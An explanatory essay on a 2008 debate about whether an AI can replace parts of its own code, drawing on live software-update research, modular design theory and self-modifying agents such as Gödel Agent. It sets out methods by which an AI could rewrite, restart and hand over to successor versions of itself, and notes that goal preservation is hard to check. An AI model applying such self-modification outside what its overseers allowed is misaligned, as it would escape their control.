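# Modular self-improvement in software, and how insight differs from blind mutation

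## The objection, the reply and the terms they use

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves the algorithms it uses to make improvements, so that later improvements can be larger or faster. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, wrote that self-improving software has been a dream of computer scientists since their field began. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether such a process would work and, if it did, how fast it would go. In December 2008, this disagreement came up in the comments under a blog post, where people argued about whether a program can replace its own parts without breaking.

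In the post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published on 1 December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued that at some point an AI would probably rise far above everything around it within weeks or hours, an event he called "FOOM". To show what would be new about it, he began with the ordinary job of writing a chess program. A programmer does this using what they know about chess and programming, and a sufficiently advanced AI could do the same. Writing the program changes neither the programmer nor the AI.

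An AI might be asked for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories, when X is the algorithm it uses for its own memory. If it finds a better one, X+1, it can rewrite its code to use it, and the improved memory will then help with all its later work, including its search for the next improvement. Yudkowsky distinguished two levels here. The "object level" is the particular problem a mind works on, such as building a bridge. The "metacognitive level" is whatever process built the mind's own algorithms, which is natural selection for humans and programmers for an AI. In the memory example the two levels become one, because the AI can use its solution to the problem to change its own algorithms.

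He distinguished this from the progress people had already made. Farming fed more inventors but didn't change their brains, and he thought that was quite unlike "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM". RAM is the working memory that holds a running program, so read literally, the phrase describes editing a program while it runs.

### The objection

A commenter answered that this kind of edit would mostly fail. The comment is only a few paragraphs long, but it contains five separate premises:

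1. Nobody can take pieces out of a running program, put other pieces in and have the program still work, unless the program is trivial.
2. The only exception would be a system whose builders had deliberately made the whole of it extremely modular, so that its parts depended on one another very little.
3. Extremely modular systems are inefficient, so the builders of an early AI are unlikely to make one.
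4. A tangled mind that operates on itself will go slowly and painfully, and will produce more dead AIs than live ones.
5. An AI will pick the easy improvements first and then run into harder ones, which take more effort and more attempts.

The commenter concluded that "takeoff", the transition from a modest AI to a vastly superhuman one, would be slow, but did not claim that self-improvement is impossible.

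The first three premises are that running programs do not survive the replacement of their parts, that modular programs might, and that nobody will build a modular one. If any of the three is false, the argument no longer rules out replacement. The commenter applied it to Yudkowsky's own example and doubted that an AI with a new retrieval mechanism would still be the "same" AI, or even a reasonably functional one. These are separate doubts, because an AI could work perfectly after the replacement and yet have different goals. That change would matter a great deal to anyone who cared about the goals, but hardly at all to an estimate of speed.

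The fourth premise relies on a comparison with the human brain, which the commenter described as a mass of interconnected systems in which no surgeon could swap one section for a faster one. Yudkowsky did not dispute this description of the brain. Two days later, comparing AIs with human minds copied into computers, he described the copied minds as spaghetti code that nobody had designed to be upgraded and that was not "hot-swappable". The two disagreed about whether an AI would resemble a brain in this respect.

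The fifth premise does not depend on the other four. A perfectly modular AI that understood itself completely could still run short of improvements worth making, so answering everything else in the comment would not by itself establish a fast takeoff.

### What it means to replace a part

The replies rely on some programming terms. Programmers write a program as source code, which is text in a programming language. A compiler turns that text into a compiled program, made up of instructions that a processor carries out. Editing the source code does not change a copy that is already running. Someone or something has to compile the new version and put it into use.

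Replacing a running program's code is awkward because of its state, which is everything the program holds in memory at a given moment, including which functions it is in the middle of executing. (A function is a named piece of code that does one job and then hands control back.) Suppose algorithm X keeps memories in one long list, in order of arrival, and X+1 keeps them in an index sorted by topic. If someone swaps the code while the program is halfway down the list, the new code has a position in a list it does not use and a million memories in a format it cannot read. An in-place update, which replaces code in a program that keeps running and keeps its state, has to deal with both problems. A reboot avoids the first by discarding the working state, but the new code must still be able to read whatever the old code saved to disk.

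The other way to avoid the difficulty is to build a successor and leave the running program unchanged. A successor is a changed copy of a system that is built and tested separately, then replaces the original.

A module is a part of a system that the other parts use only through a stated interface, which specifies the inputs, outputs and behaviour they may assume. A memory module's interface might guarantee that a caller who supplies a cue gets back every stored item that matches it. Any algorithm that meets this guarantee can replace X. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part requires or causes changes in others, and it can exist where no interface mentions it. If the AI's planning code relies on X returning the oldest memory first, which the interface never guaranteed, an X+1 that returns memories in a different order will break the planner even though it satisfies the interface.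 In these terms, the commenter's second premise is that replacement works only where coupling is very low throughout, and the third is that low coupling slows a system too much for anyone to want it.

### The replies

Other commenters disputed the first premise with counterexamples. Programmers had been replacing parts of running Lisp systems since the language's early days in the late 1950s, and the makers of telephone switches and network routers designed them to be upgraded while running because downtime was unacceptable. One commenter mentioned device drivers, the small programs through which a computer operates a printer or a graphics card, some of which an ordinary desktop machine can replace without restarting.

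The same commenter also gave a different sort of answer, that the AI could probably just reboot if it needed to. On this view, even if running programs do not survive being modified, an AI does not have to be running at the time.

One commenter replied to the claim about efficiency by pointing to whole-program compilation, in which the compiler optimises across the boundaries between modules. Programmers get the benefit of modularity while they write and check the code, and the compiler then turns it into what the commenter called "an efficient spaghetti mess". On this view, an AI could reason about modular source code and run a fast, tangled version of it. However, the compiled program may have no separate modules left to replace, so this approach suits a rebuild and restart better than an in-place update.

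One commenter suggested picturing an AI that designs the next AI using itself as the template. The commenter thought an AI would more likely modify itself in place, but that this made no difference to the argument and only made it harder to think about, since each version would in many ways be a new entity anyway. The distinction does matter to the fourth premise, which concerns dead AIs. If the original keeps running while it tests a successor, a failed change wastes the time and computing power that went into one bad copy but doesn't harm the AI itself. The premise then becomes a claim about how many copies fail and how much time and computing power each failure uses.

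People still use the term both for an AI that changes itself and for one that builds a replacement. A later forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, separates "easy RSI", in which AI researchers take over from human ones and develop other, better AIs, from "hard RSI", in which an AI makes a new version of itself with the same memories and goals but a more efficient design. In its example of hard RSI, which it calls completely unrealistic, a language model replaces one type of internal component with another and "somehow it doesn't lobotomize itself in the process". The post's doubt about this example is nearly the same as the 2008 objection, applied to a neural network.

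Ben Jones, another commenter, disputed the fourth premise. He argued that the comparison with brain surgery failed because a human who studies neuroscience has to guess, whereas an AI that truly understood every line of its own code could change it much as it liked, without trial and error. He then asked what such algorithms would look like, but jokingly dismissed the question as a detail for the "code monkeys". Nobody in the thread, including those on his side, had an answer.

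In reply to the objection, Yudkowsky agreed with the others that plenty of software is written for modular upgrades. He added that an AI with insight into its own algorithms does not find its changes "by random testing like it was bloody evolution". He said a Friendly AI, his term for one designed to be reliably good for people, would use "deterministic abstract reasoning" to choose them. He left the explanation of how that would work for another post.

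### Blind change and insight

The comparison with evolution rests on mutation and selection. A mutation is a change in an organism's genes that occurs without regard to whether it will help. Selection is the process by which useful mutations spread, because organisms that have them leave more offspring. Blind variation is the general name for changes produced without regard to their value and sorted afterwards. A program can work the same way if it alters lines of code at random, runs the result and keeps whatever does better. In the post, Yudkowsky described natural selection as a search of the immediate neighbourhood of the present design, "over and over and over", with nothing akin to insight.

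Insight, as he defined it there, is knowledge about the structure of the search space that greatly reduces the work needed to solve a wide range of problems, as calculus did for physics. For a system that changes itself, a narrower definition is more useful: knowing what a part does and why, well enough to predict the effect of a change before trying it. A year earlier, Self-Aware Systems (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's company, had similarly described a self-improving system as one that reasons about possible changes to itself using a model of its own program, programming language, hardware and logic.

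Most of what human programmers do falls between random change and complete foresight. They have a fair idea of why a change should help, but they still run tests to check whether it does. Evaluate-and-select means choosing which self-modifications to keep by running the modified systems on test tasks. Those modifications can be educated guesses or random ones, so a system that tests its changes may have considerable insight or none.

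Yudkowsky also conceded that a poorly written AI might begin as just the kind of mess the commenter described, and might lack the insight to make changes better than random ones. Such an AI would get much less out of self-improvement and would "probably stay inert". Elsewhere in the thread, a programmer named Hal Finney asked what "better" would even mean for a memory algorithm. Yudkowsky added in his answer that without insight, human programmers would have to do most of the work of improving the AI. This is consistent with his post, where he expected people to improve an AI until it could make improvements large enough to lead to others. The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Both thought that a tangled AI with no understanding of itself would improve itself slowly or not at all, but they disagreed about whether AIs would stay like that.

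### Lines of code and learned numbers

Everyone in the thread wrote as if an AI would consist of code that a person, or perhaps the AI itself, could read. Much of a present-day AI system is not readable code. A neural network computes with weights, learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but they do not choose the values, and a person could understand every line of the source code without knowing what any particular weight contributes. An agent built on a language model, which is a neural network trained on text, also has a scaffold, which consists of the ordinary code, prompts (written instructions to the model), memory and tools that turn the model into an agent. Algorithm X might be a file of readable code in the scaffold, with a clear interface, or it might equally be something the network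 does with its weights, with no identifiable location.

This changes what counts as evidence for each premise. The long engineering record of live updates can show whether running programs survive the replacement of their parts. Testing the claims that only extreme modularity would allow such replacement, and that modularity is too inefficient for an early AI, requires measuring how far changes spread through real software and how much efficiency is lost at the boundaries between modules. For a neural network, the first question is whether it has replaceable parts at all.

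The premise about dead AIs draws on more sources than the other premises. It depends on how well blind mutation and selection can do, how much insight a system can have into its own algorithms, and whether proof could justify a change before anyone runs it, which would be one way to achieve "deterministic abstract reasoning". Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code now quantify the failures. The last premise, that easy gains run out, needs different evidence, about how improving one part of a system affects the speed of the whole and the rate of its further improvement.

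## Replacing part of a program while it runs

The first premise in the 2008 comment was that only a trivial program could survive having its parts replaced while it runs. Programmers call such replacement dynamic software updating, and by 2009 people had been working on it for more than thirty years (Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues, *A Testing Based Empirical Study of Dynamic Software Update Safety Restrictions*, 2009). Ericsson designed the programming language Erlang for telephone switches and similar equipment, and engineers regularly use its update features to patch systems already in service. Ksplice applies security patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without a reboot.

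An operating system kernel is not a trivial program, so the premise is false if taken literally. But the commenter was right that replacement can easily break things. The research on live updates is useful here mainly because it shows how often that happens and what people have to do to prevent it.

### The steps of an in-place update

Most of this research concerns servers, programs that wait for a request from another computer, handle it and go back to waiting. The code that repeats these steps is the server's main loop. Suppose the memory algorithm X runs inside such a loop, and someone wants to replace X and its long list with X+1 and its index.

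Before the update, the program keeps running until it reaches a safe point. Ideally this is the top of the loop, where it has finished one retrieval and not started the next, so no function is partway through the list.

The updating system then loads the compiled code for X+1 into memory and redirects calls to it. Ginseng, a research system for C programs, compiles the program so that every function call first looks up the function's current address, then installs a new version by changing that address. Ksplice redirects calls by rewriting parts of the running code. In both systems, new calls reach the new version, while a function already running continues with its old code until it finishes.

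The next step is to convert the data, which is called state transfer. Someone has to write a routine that goes through X's list and files each memory under its topic. The routine sometimes needs information that the old version never recorded. For example, if the new version gives every memory a priority, the routine has to make one up for each old memory. Some systems convert everything at once, but Ginseng converts many items only when the program next uses them.

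Finally, the program resumes at the place in the new code that matches where it stopped, in this case the top of the loop.

Long-running functions complicate the scheme. A server's main loop sits inside a function that may not finish for months, and a new version of that function would not take effect until then. Programmers get around this by moving the body of the loop into a small separate function. The loop calls this function on every pass, so the first pass after an update uses the new code.

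Hayden and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong when an update is badly timed. In the old version of a program, a function called "foo" returns the sum of two numbers. A second function, "bar", has a number z that starts at 0, and it calls foo to add 5 to z. In the new version, foo takes the memory address of a number and adds 5 to the number stored there, so the new bar passes the address of z instead of its value. Either version works if started from scratch, and bar does the same job in both.

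Now suppose the update arrives just as bar starts to run. The old bar continues and passes the number 0 to foo. But the call reaches the new foo, which treats the 0 as a memory address. The program crashes because it has no usable data at address 0.

Neither version of the program has a bug. The programmer changed the two functions together because they depended on each other, but the update ran the old version of one with the new version of the other.

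### How often a badly timed update fails

The same researchers measured how common these failures are in two widely used servers: OpenSSH, which lets people log in securely to a remote computer, and vsftpd, which transfers files. They prepared 18 updates from about three years of each program's releases, with each update turning one release into the next.

They then allowed the update to happen just before almost any function call. They ran each program's tests many times, applying the update at a different moment each time, and counted a run as a success if the test still passed. There were 9.8 million combinations of test and moment, but many had to give the same result, since it makes no difference whether an update happens just before or just after a call it does not affect. The researchers therefore ran about 620,000 combinations and scaled up the results.

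With no restriction on timing, 1.48 million of the 9.8 million runs failed, or 15%. The researchers compared this with two automatic checks that existing systems use:

- Activeness safety refuses an update while any function that it changes is still active, meaning that the function is running or is waiting for another function to return. It would have prevented the crash in the example, because bar had changed and was running. Ksplice uses this check.
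- Con-freeness safety is more relaxed. It lets old code carry on after the update as long as that code will not call a function, or use any data, whose type has changed. (A type specifies what kind of data something is, such as a number or an address.) It would also have prevented the crash, but it would have allowed the update as soon as bar had finished its call to foo.

They also tried having a person choose where an update could happen. The person chose three places in OpenSSH and two in vsftpd, all at the top of the programs' main loops.

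| When updates could happen | Runs allowed | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before almost any function call | 9,806,945 | 1,483,801 | 15% |
| Con-freeness safety | 3,192,113 | 47,887 | 1.5% |
| Activeness safety | 2,028,687 | 495 | 0.02% |
| Hand-chosen points | 8,241 | 0 | 0% |

These counts are the sums of the paper's figures for the two programs. Several percentages in its text do not match them, including those for the two checks.

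Both checks removed nearly all the failures, but they also blocked most of the updates that would have worked. Of the 8.3 million runs that succeeded with no restriction, con-freeness safety allowed 38% and activeness safety only 24%. Applied strictly, activeness safety would have blocked every update, because every update changed "main", the function where a C program starts, and main stays active until the program ends. The researchers got the 24% figure by assuming that programmers had first moved the startup code into separate functions.

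Failure rates also varied widely between updates around the 15% average. One OpenSSH update changed the bodies of six functions and didn't fail once in 705,322 runs. Another changed 172 function bodies, ten data types and the inputs or outputs of 13 functions, and it failed in 73% of runs. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because a vsftpd update that changed only ten function bodies and one data type failed in 20% of runs. Five of the 18 updates left all types and all functions' inputs and outputs unchanged, and none of them failed. But those five were also fairly small, so it is hard to know how much the unchanged interfaces helped.

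*Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing* (Hayden, Smith and colleagues, 2012), a longer version of the study, added a chat server and more tests. With no restriction, 1.87 million of 14.2 million runs (13%) failed. Con-freeness safety let through 49,075 failures, and activeness safety let through the same 495 as before. The hand-chosen points again produced no failures, in 11,360 runs.

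The hand-chosen points also took the least work. Programmers already had to find the main loops to split them up, so marking the top of each loop took no extra effort. With con-freeness safety, programmers sometimes needed considerable effort to work out why the check rejected a harmless update. Waiting for a hand-chosen point didn't take long either. Most passes through a loop took less than a millisecond, and the longest delay came from a test that told the server to sleep for three seconds.

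Joe Armstrong, one of Erlang's designers, gives similar advice. Erlang gives programmers some control over whether a call goes to the newest version of a function or to the version that matches the calling code. If they use the newest version only for the call that starts the next pass through the loop, each request runs entirely on old code or entirely on new code, which prevents a mixture like the one in the foo example.

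Zero failures in 11,360 runs is good evidence that these updates were safe, but not proof. The tests covered less than half of OpenSSH's lines of code and between 53% and 61% of the lines in the other two programs, so they would have missed any failure in the remaining code.

### Failures that the checks missed

In the crash example, the old code passed the wrong type of data, which both checks are guaranteed to prevent. The failures they missed were of a different kind. One vsftpd update moved the line that tells the user's computer that a file has arrived. The line had been in an inner function, and the update put it in the outer function that calls the inner one. If the update came after the outer function had started but before it called the inner one, the old outer function called the new inner function, and neither contained the line. The file arrived, but the user's computer never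 got the message and the transfer timed out. Con-freeness safety allows the update at that point because all the types match, but activeness safety prevents it because the outer function has changed and is still running.

One group of OpenSSH failures passed both checks. The server sends a packet of data to the user's computer, which later sends it back. The update changed the packet's format. If the update came while the packet was away, the new code received it in the old format and couldn't read it. The function that sends the packet had already finished and the function that reads it had not yet started, so neither was active. Programmers would normally handle a format change by writing a conversion routine, but here the data to be converted was on the user's computer.

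That failure seems particularly relevant to an AI that changes its own memory system. Such an AI might keep notes in files, or rely on other programs that store data in a format it gave them, so converting everything in its own working memory would not be enough.

The preparation for live updates partly caused another OpenSSH failure. The new version set up a piece of data earlier than the old version did, so an update applied between those two points could skip the setup and crash the server. Activeness safety would have blocked this update in the original code. But the setup was now in one of the startup functions that the researchers had split off to keep the check from blocking every update. That function was no longer active when the update arrived, so the check allowed it.

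### Why no automatic check can be perfect

Better checks would reduce these failures, but their accuracy has a limit. Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) proved in *A formal framework for on-line software version change* that the validity of a live update is in general undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program and every update. They define an update as valid if the updated program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached had it started from scratch.

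Suppose an update is harmless unless the old code, which is still running, goes on to call a particular function. A perfect check for harmful updates would have to determine whether the old code will ever make that call. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can answer this kind of question for all programs.

A fully automatic check therefore has to allow some bad updates or refuse some good ones, and the two checks in the table do both.

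The theorem still leaves room for self-improvement, because it rules out only a check that is right about every program at every moment. A programmer or an AI needs only a few moments in one particular program when they can tell that an update is safe, and they can write the program so that such moments come up often. The hand-chosen points at the top of a main loop work because little is happening there, which leaves little to reason about. Gupta and colleagues also found conditions that guarantee an update is valid for programs in one common style of language. A check based on these conditions will refuse some valid updates, but an AI can wait a millisecond and try again, or restart the program.

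### Kitsune and the work of making a program updatable

The Maryland group that ran the OpenSSH study later built an updating system around hand-chosen points. *Kitsune* (Hayden, Saur and colleagues, 2014) describes a system for C programs that replaces the whole program at once instead of one function at a time.

A Kitsune program runs under a small piece of code called the driver. The programmer marks update points, usually at the top of long-running loops. When a new version is available, the program runs to the next update point and returns control to the driver. The driver loads the entire new version and starts it from the beginning, while the old version's data, open files and network connections remain available. The programmer adds code to the startup routine so that, during an update, the new version takes over the old data instead of creating new data, then goes straight to the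 matching update point.

When a data format changes, the programmer writes a short description of how to convert the old format to the new one. A tool generates conversion code from these descriptions. That code starts from the program's variables, follows every reference from one piece of data to the next, and converts whatever needs it. After the update, Kitsune frees the memory that held the old copies.

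The researchers used Kitsune on six popular open-source programs, each with three months to three years of updates. They had to change 57 to 529 lines of code per program, counting all its versions. The amount of work depended more on the amount and complexity of the data a program kept in memory than on the program's length. Icecast, which streams audio, has 16,000 lines and needed 134 changes. Snort, which watches a network for attacks, has 215,000 lines and needed 529. The descriptions for converting data took 27 to 297 lines per program. An update usually paused the program for less than 40 milliseconds, and never for more than 400. The programs ran at about their normal speed the rest of the time.

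These results also count against part of the second premise, that only an extremely modular system could survive having its parts replaced. The six programs were ordinary servers that the researchers later adapted. Kitsune also lets programmers change a program's internal structure as much as they like between versions, because it never has to fit a new function among old ones. Low coupling may still make it much easier to write a new version that works.

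Kitsune can update every part of a program except the driver, which is 120 lines long and has to keep running while everything else changes. An AI that wanted to rewrite all of itself would face the same restriction, but it wouldn't be much of an obstacle, because the AI could change the driver too if it was willing to restart.

Programs that do several things at once are harder to update because each strand of activity, or thread, has to reach a safe point and wait there for the others. If a thread waits while holding something that another thread needs to continue, the update never happens. *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs*, by Hayden, Saur and colleagues, measured how long this wait takes in six multithreaded programs. With an average of 22 changed lines per program, most of them got all their threads to a safe point in less than a millisecond.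 Icecast took about a tenth of a second because its programmers had written pauses into it. When the researchers only marked the safe points and changed nothing else, two of the programs never got all their threads to one. The study measured only the waiting and did not apply any updates.

In all these studies, people chose the safe points and wrote the conversion code. They also started with releases that a program's maintainers had already finished, so the new version was known to work by itself. An AI that replaces X with X+1 must first write an X+1 that works. The studies are evidence that the replacement itself is manageable, but they don't show how often an AI would write a version worth installing.

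### AI agents that change their own code while running

Some AI agents already update themselves while running. The scaffold of a language-model agent is usually written in Python, which lets a running program replace its own functions. Gödel Agent, a research system from 2024, uses this ability to read and change its own code in memory as it runs, including the code that makes the changes. Live-SWE-agent, a software-repair agent from 2025, starts with little more than access to a command line and writes extra tools for itself during a task.

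Adding a tool is about the easiest in-place update, because no old code calls the new tool and no old data needs converting. Replacing the agent's main loop is harder, for the same reason it was hard in OpenSSH.

In one respect, a running agent should be easier to update than a running server, because an agent works in steps. In each step, the scaffold sends text to the language model and waits for a reply. The end of a step is a natural safe point. Much of the agent's state at that moment is the written record of the task so far, which a new version of the scaffold can often use without conversion. An agent that keeps a database or runs several tools at once loses some of this advantage.

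Both agents change the scaffold and leave the language model's weights unchanged. They show that the readable part of an AI system can be replaced while the system runs, though there was little doubt about this after Erlang. They don't test whether part of the network could be replaced in the same way.

### Changing a copy instead

An AI could avoid most of these difficulties by changing a copy of its code instead of the code that is running. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later self-improving agent, does this.

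Building a successor avoids the timing problem. The old bar never calls the new foo, because the two versions never run as parts of the same program. Nobody has to find a safe point mid-run or perform the checks in the table.

But the successor still needs the original's data, and moving data through a disk is slower than leaving it in memory. Redis, one of the six programs in the Kitsune study, stores data for other programs. With 15 gigabytes in memory, it took up to 40 seconds to save everything to disk and load it again. Memcached, a similar program that holds temporary copies of data, loses them in a restart. Facebook found this enough of a nuisance to build its own version, which keeps the data in a separate area of memory and reconnects to it after a restart. But the program that reconnects can't store its data in a different format, so this wouldn't help with replacing X by X+1.

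A 40-second outage is long for a telephone switch, but probably not for an AI working on its own design. A thousand such restarts would take about eleven hours. That would matter if the whole takeoff took an afternoon, though even then the AI could install many changes in one restart. If the takeoff took weeks, restarts would add little to the total. An AI would most likely spend far more time finding and testing improvements than installing them. The commenter who said that the AI could probably just reboot was therefore right about the main point. Even if live replacement had been impossible, that would have been weak evidence for a slow takeoff.

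In practice the two methods are closer than they seemed in the 2008 thread. Kitsune loads a complete new program, starts it and passes it the old data. This counts as an in-place update because the program keeps its state and connections, but in most other ways it resembles handing over to a successor. The main differences are that the handover takes milliseconds and the old version does not remain as a backup.

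### Whether the new part fits

A restart doesn't guarantee that X+1 will work with the rest of the AI. If the planning code relies on getting the oldest memory first, that code will break whether the AI installs X+1 live or builds it into a successor. Testing X+1 by itself won't reveal the problem, because X+1 meets its interface specification.

McCamant and Ernst (2003), in *Predicting Problems Caused by Component Upgrades*, developed a technique for ordinary software that predicts, before anyone installs a supposedly compatible replacement part, whether it might change how the whole system behaves. The technique considers how that particular system uses the part, because the same upgrade can be good for one system and bad for another. An AI would likewise have to test X+1 with its own planner and retrieval habits, rather than rely only on a good score on a general test of memory algorithms.

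A successor makes this kind of testing easier and safer, since the AI can run the complete new system before relying on it. It doesn't make the tests more thorough. The planner might need the oldest memory first only in rare situations, and if no test includes one, the successor will go into service with the fault.

### In what sense it is the "same" AI

The commenter also doubted that an AI with a new retrieval mechanism would still be the "same" AI. Researchers on live updates face a more practical form of this question, because they can't say whether an update worked until they decide what it should have preserved. Hayden, Magill and colleagues reviewed the earlier answers in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* and found problems with each.

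The strictest definition of a correct update required the new program to behave exactly as the old one did. By that definition, every bug fix and every improvement an AI makes to itself would count as a failure.

Gupta's definition allows improvements because it only requires the program to eventually reach a state that the new version could have reached by itself. Hayden and colleagues objected that this is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others, and they showed both faults with a real update to vsftpd. The update limited the number of connections from any one computer. If a computer already has more connections than the limit when the update arrives, people would expect the server to keep them open. But the new version, started fresh, would never have allowed so many, so the update is invalid if they stay open indefinitely. An update that cut off every user would be valid, although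 live updates are meant to avoid that.

They concluded that no single definition would suit every program, and that programmers should instead list what an update has to preserve. Each item on the list works like a test written from a user's point of view. For a program that stores data, one item might require that if a user saves a value under some name and the program is updated at any permitted moment afterwards, looking up that name still returns the value. This must hold for any name and value, and for any sequence of other actions in between. Other items can describe new behaviour, such as a delete command that the old version didn't have.

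The researchers then combined the old version, the new version and the conversion code into one program that simulates an update at any permitted moment, and checked it with existing error-finding tools. They tried this on updates to Redis and on some small programs of their own. The tools found mistakes in the conversion code, including some that the researchers had made by accident. Checking a combined program took about four times as long as checking a single version. The method leaves out a server's main loop and its networking code, and it can only find violations of the items that somebody wrote down.

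This approach suits the memory example quite well. One item could be that the AI can retrieve under X+1 whatever it stored under X, and another that its planner still produces sensible plans. An AI that passed both would at least be "reasonably functional", in the commenter's phrase.

It is harder to check that an update has preserved an AI's goals than that it has preserved stored data. A programmer can define precisely what it means for a stored value to survive an update, and can check by looking the value up. There is no comparably simple check for whether an AI still wants what it wanted before, and restarting the program doesn't provide one. An AI that cared about its goals would need some other reason to trust its successor, such as a proof.

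## How modular design limits the effects of a change, and what it costs

A new part has to work with the rest of the program, however the AI installs it. This gets harder the more the rest of the program depends on how the old part worked. The commenter addressed this dependence in the second and third premises, which were that only an extremely modular AI could replace its own parts and that nobody would build an early AI that way.

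### What a module hides

By the early 1970s programmers routinely divided their programs into modules, but this didn't always help. Parnas (1972) pointed out in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that the systems people most often cited as troubled were highly modular. He argued that the benefit depends on where programmers draw the boundaries between modules.

Parnas's example was a program that produces an index. It takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes extra versions of each one by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "War and Peace" also becomes "and Peace War" and "Peace War and". The program then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so that a reader can find a title by any word in it. A good programmer could write this in a week or two, but he treated it as a large project and divided it in two different ways.

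The conventional design has separate modules for reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing. A fifth module runs the others in order. Each step stores its results in a table in memory, and later steps read the table directly.

In Parnas's own design, each module is defined by "its knowledge of a design decision which it hides from all others". For example, one module stores the lines. Another module that needs the third character of the second word of line five gets it by calling the storage module, which doesn't reveal how the line is stored. Parnas listed five decisions that a programmer might want to change and worked out which modules each change would affect.

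| Decision that changes | Modules affected, one module per step | Modules affected, one module per hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Whether all the lines stay in main memory | All | One |
| How characters are packed in memory | All | One |
| Whether to store the shifted lines or only an index to them | Shifting, sorting and printing | One |
| When to do the sorting | At least sorting and printing | One |

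The storage module resembles the memory algorithm X. Almost everything the program does involves the storage module, yet a programmer can completely change how it stores the lines without touching any other module. A heavily used module therefore doesn't have to be highly coupled, because coupling depends on how much the other parts rely on the details of how it works.

This weakens the second premise. To replace X, an AI needs a clean boundary around X, and it matters little whether the code outside that boundary is disorganized. The commenter required the entire system to be modular, but an AI would need that only if it wanted to be able to replace any part of itself.

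### Nearly decomposable systems

In most real systems the parts affect one another at least a little. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, called such a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those inside them, but too strong to ignore.

He illustrated this with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room will have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After a few days the whole building will be at about the same temperature.

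Simon stated this exactly with a table that has a row and a column for every cubicle. Each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles of each room are listed together, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal. The system is fully decomposable if every number outside the blocks is zero. It is nearly decomposable if every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε, so whether a system qualifies depends on the ε chosen.

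In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, just as the temperature of a room eventually depends on the average temperature next door and not on the temperature of any particular cubicle.

When an AI replaces a module, the effects on other modules may be small in the short run but build up over time. Suppose X+1 slightly favours recent memories. An hour-long test might reveal nothing wrong, because the planner still gets nearly everything it needs. Over several weeks, though, the planner might gradually stop using what the AI learned early on. To detect such weak effects, the AI would have to run its tests long enough for them to accumulate, or know in advance where to look.

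Engineers can draw a similar table for software. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) used such tables, called design structure matrices, to map the dependencies between the elements of a program and compare the structures of Linux and the Mozilla web browser. An AI could map the dependencies in its own source code this way before deciding what to change.

### How dependencies multiply the risk

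A simple, illustrative model shows roughly how much coupling matters. Suppose that k other parts depend on the part an AI wants to replace, and that the replacement breaks each dependency independently with probability p. The change works only if no dependency breaks, which has probability (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, the change works 90% of the time with two dependencies, 60% with ten, and 8% with fifty. If the AI writes a fresh version after each failure, it needs an average of 1.1 attempts with two dependencies and 13 with fifty.

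Twelve failures for every success roughly matches the commenter's prediction of more dead AIs than live ones. But the result depends on p as much as on k. If the AI understands its dependencies well enough to reduce p to 0.01, a change with fifty dependencies works 61% of the time, about as often as a change with ten dependencies at the original p. Insight and modularity can therefore each compensate for a considerable lack of the other.

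Real dependencies don't break independently. If fifty parts assume the same data format, changing the format will break all of them unless a conversion routine keeps them working. When failures cluster like this, the chance that nothing breaks is higher than the formula gives.

### The two watchmakers

Simon used a story about two watchmakers to show why it helps to build things from stable pieces. Hora and Tempus each make watches with about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts each, then combines ten of these into a larger unit and ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

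Suppose there is a probability p = 0.01 of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Simon compared the two men in three steps:

1. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus has to complete one. This counts against Hora by a factor of 111.
2. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average, and costs Hora about five. This counts against Tempus by a factor of 20.
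3. Tempus gets through a whole assembly without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora does so with probability 0.99^10, or about nine times in ten. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Tempus takes about (1/111) × 20 × 20,000, or 3,600, times as long to make a watch, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

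The shortcut in the second step exaggerates the difference. The expected number of parts a watchmaker has to add before he completes n in a row is ((1 − p)^−n − 1)/p. This is about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies combined, so the true ratio is nearer 2,000. Simon's figure is too high because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them succeed and use all ten. The conclusion still clearly holds, and Simon said that nobody should take the number seriously as an estimate for evolution.

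An AI can save a copy of its complete code at any time, so unlike Tempus's watches, even a very tangled program doesn't fall apart when work on it stops. The parable applies better to a change that can't be tested until it is finished. If an AI has to make 1,000 edits before its new version will run, a mistake in any of them can break that version, and the AI may not be able to tell which edit caused the failure. If it can test the work after every ten edits, a mistake ruins much less of it.

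### Testing one module at a time

Simon's other example was a safe with ten dials, each with 100 possible settings. There are 100^10 combinations, so a burglar who tried them blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 attempts for each, or about 500 in all.

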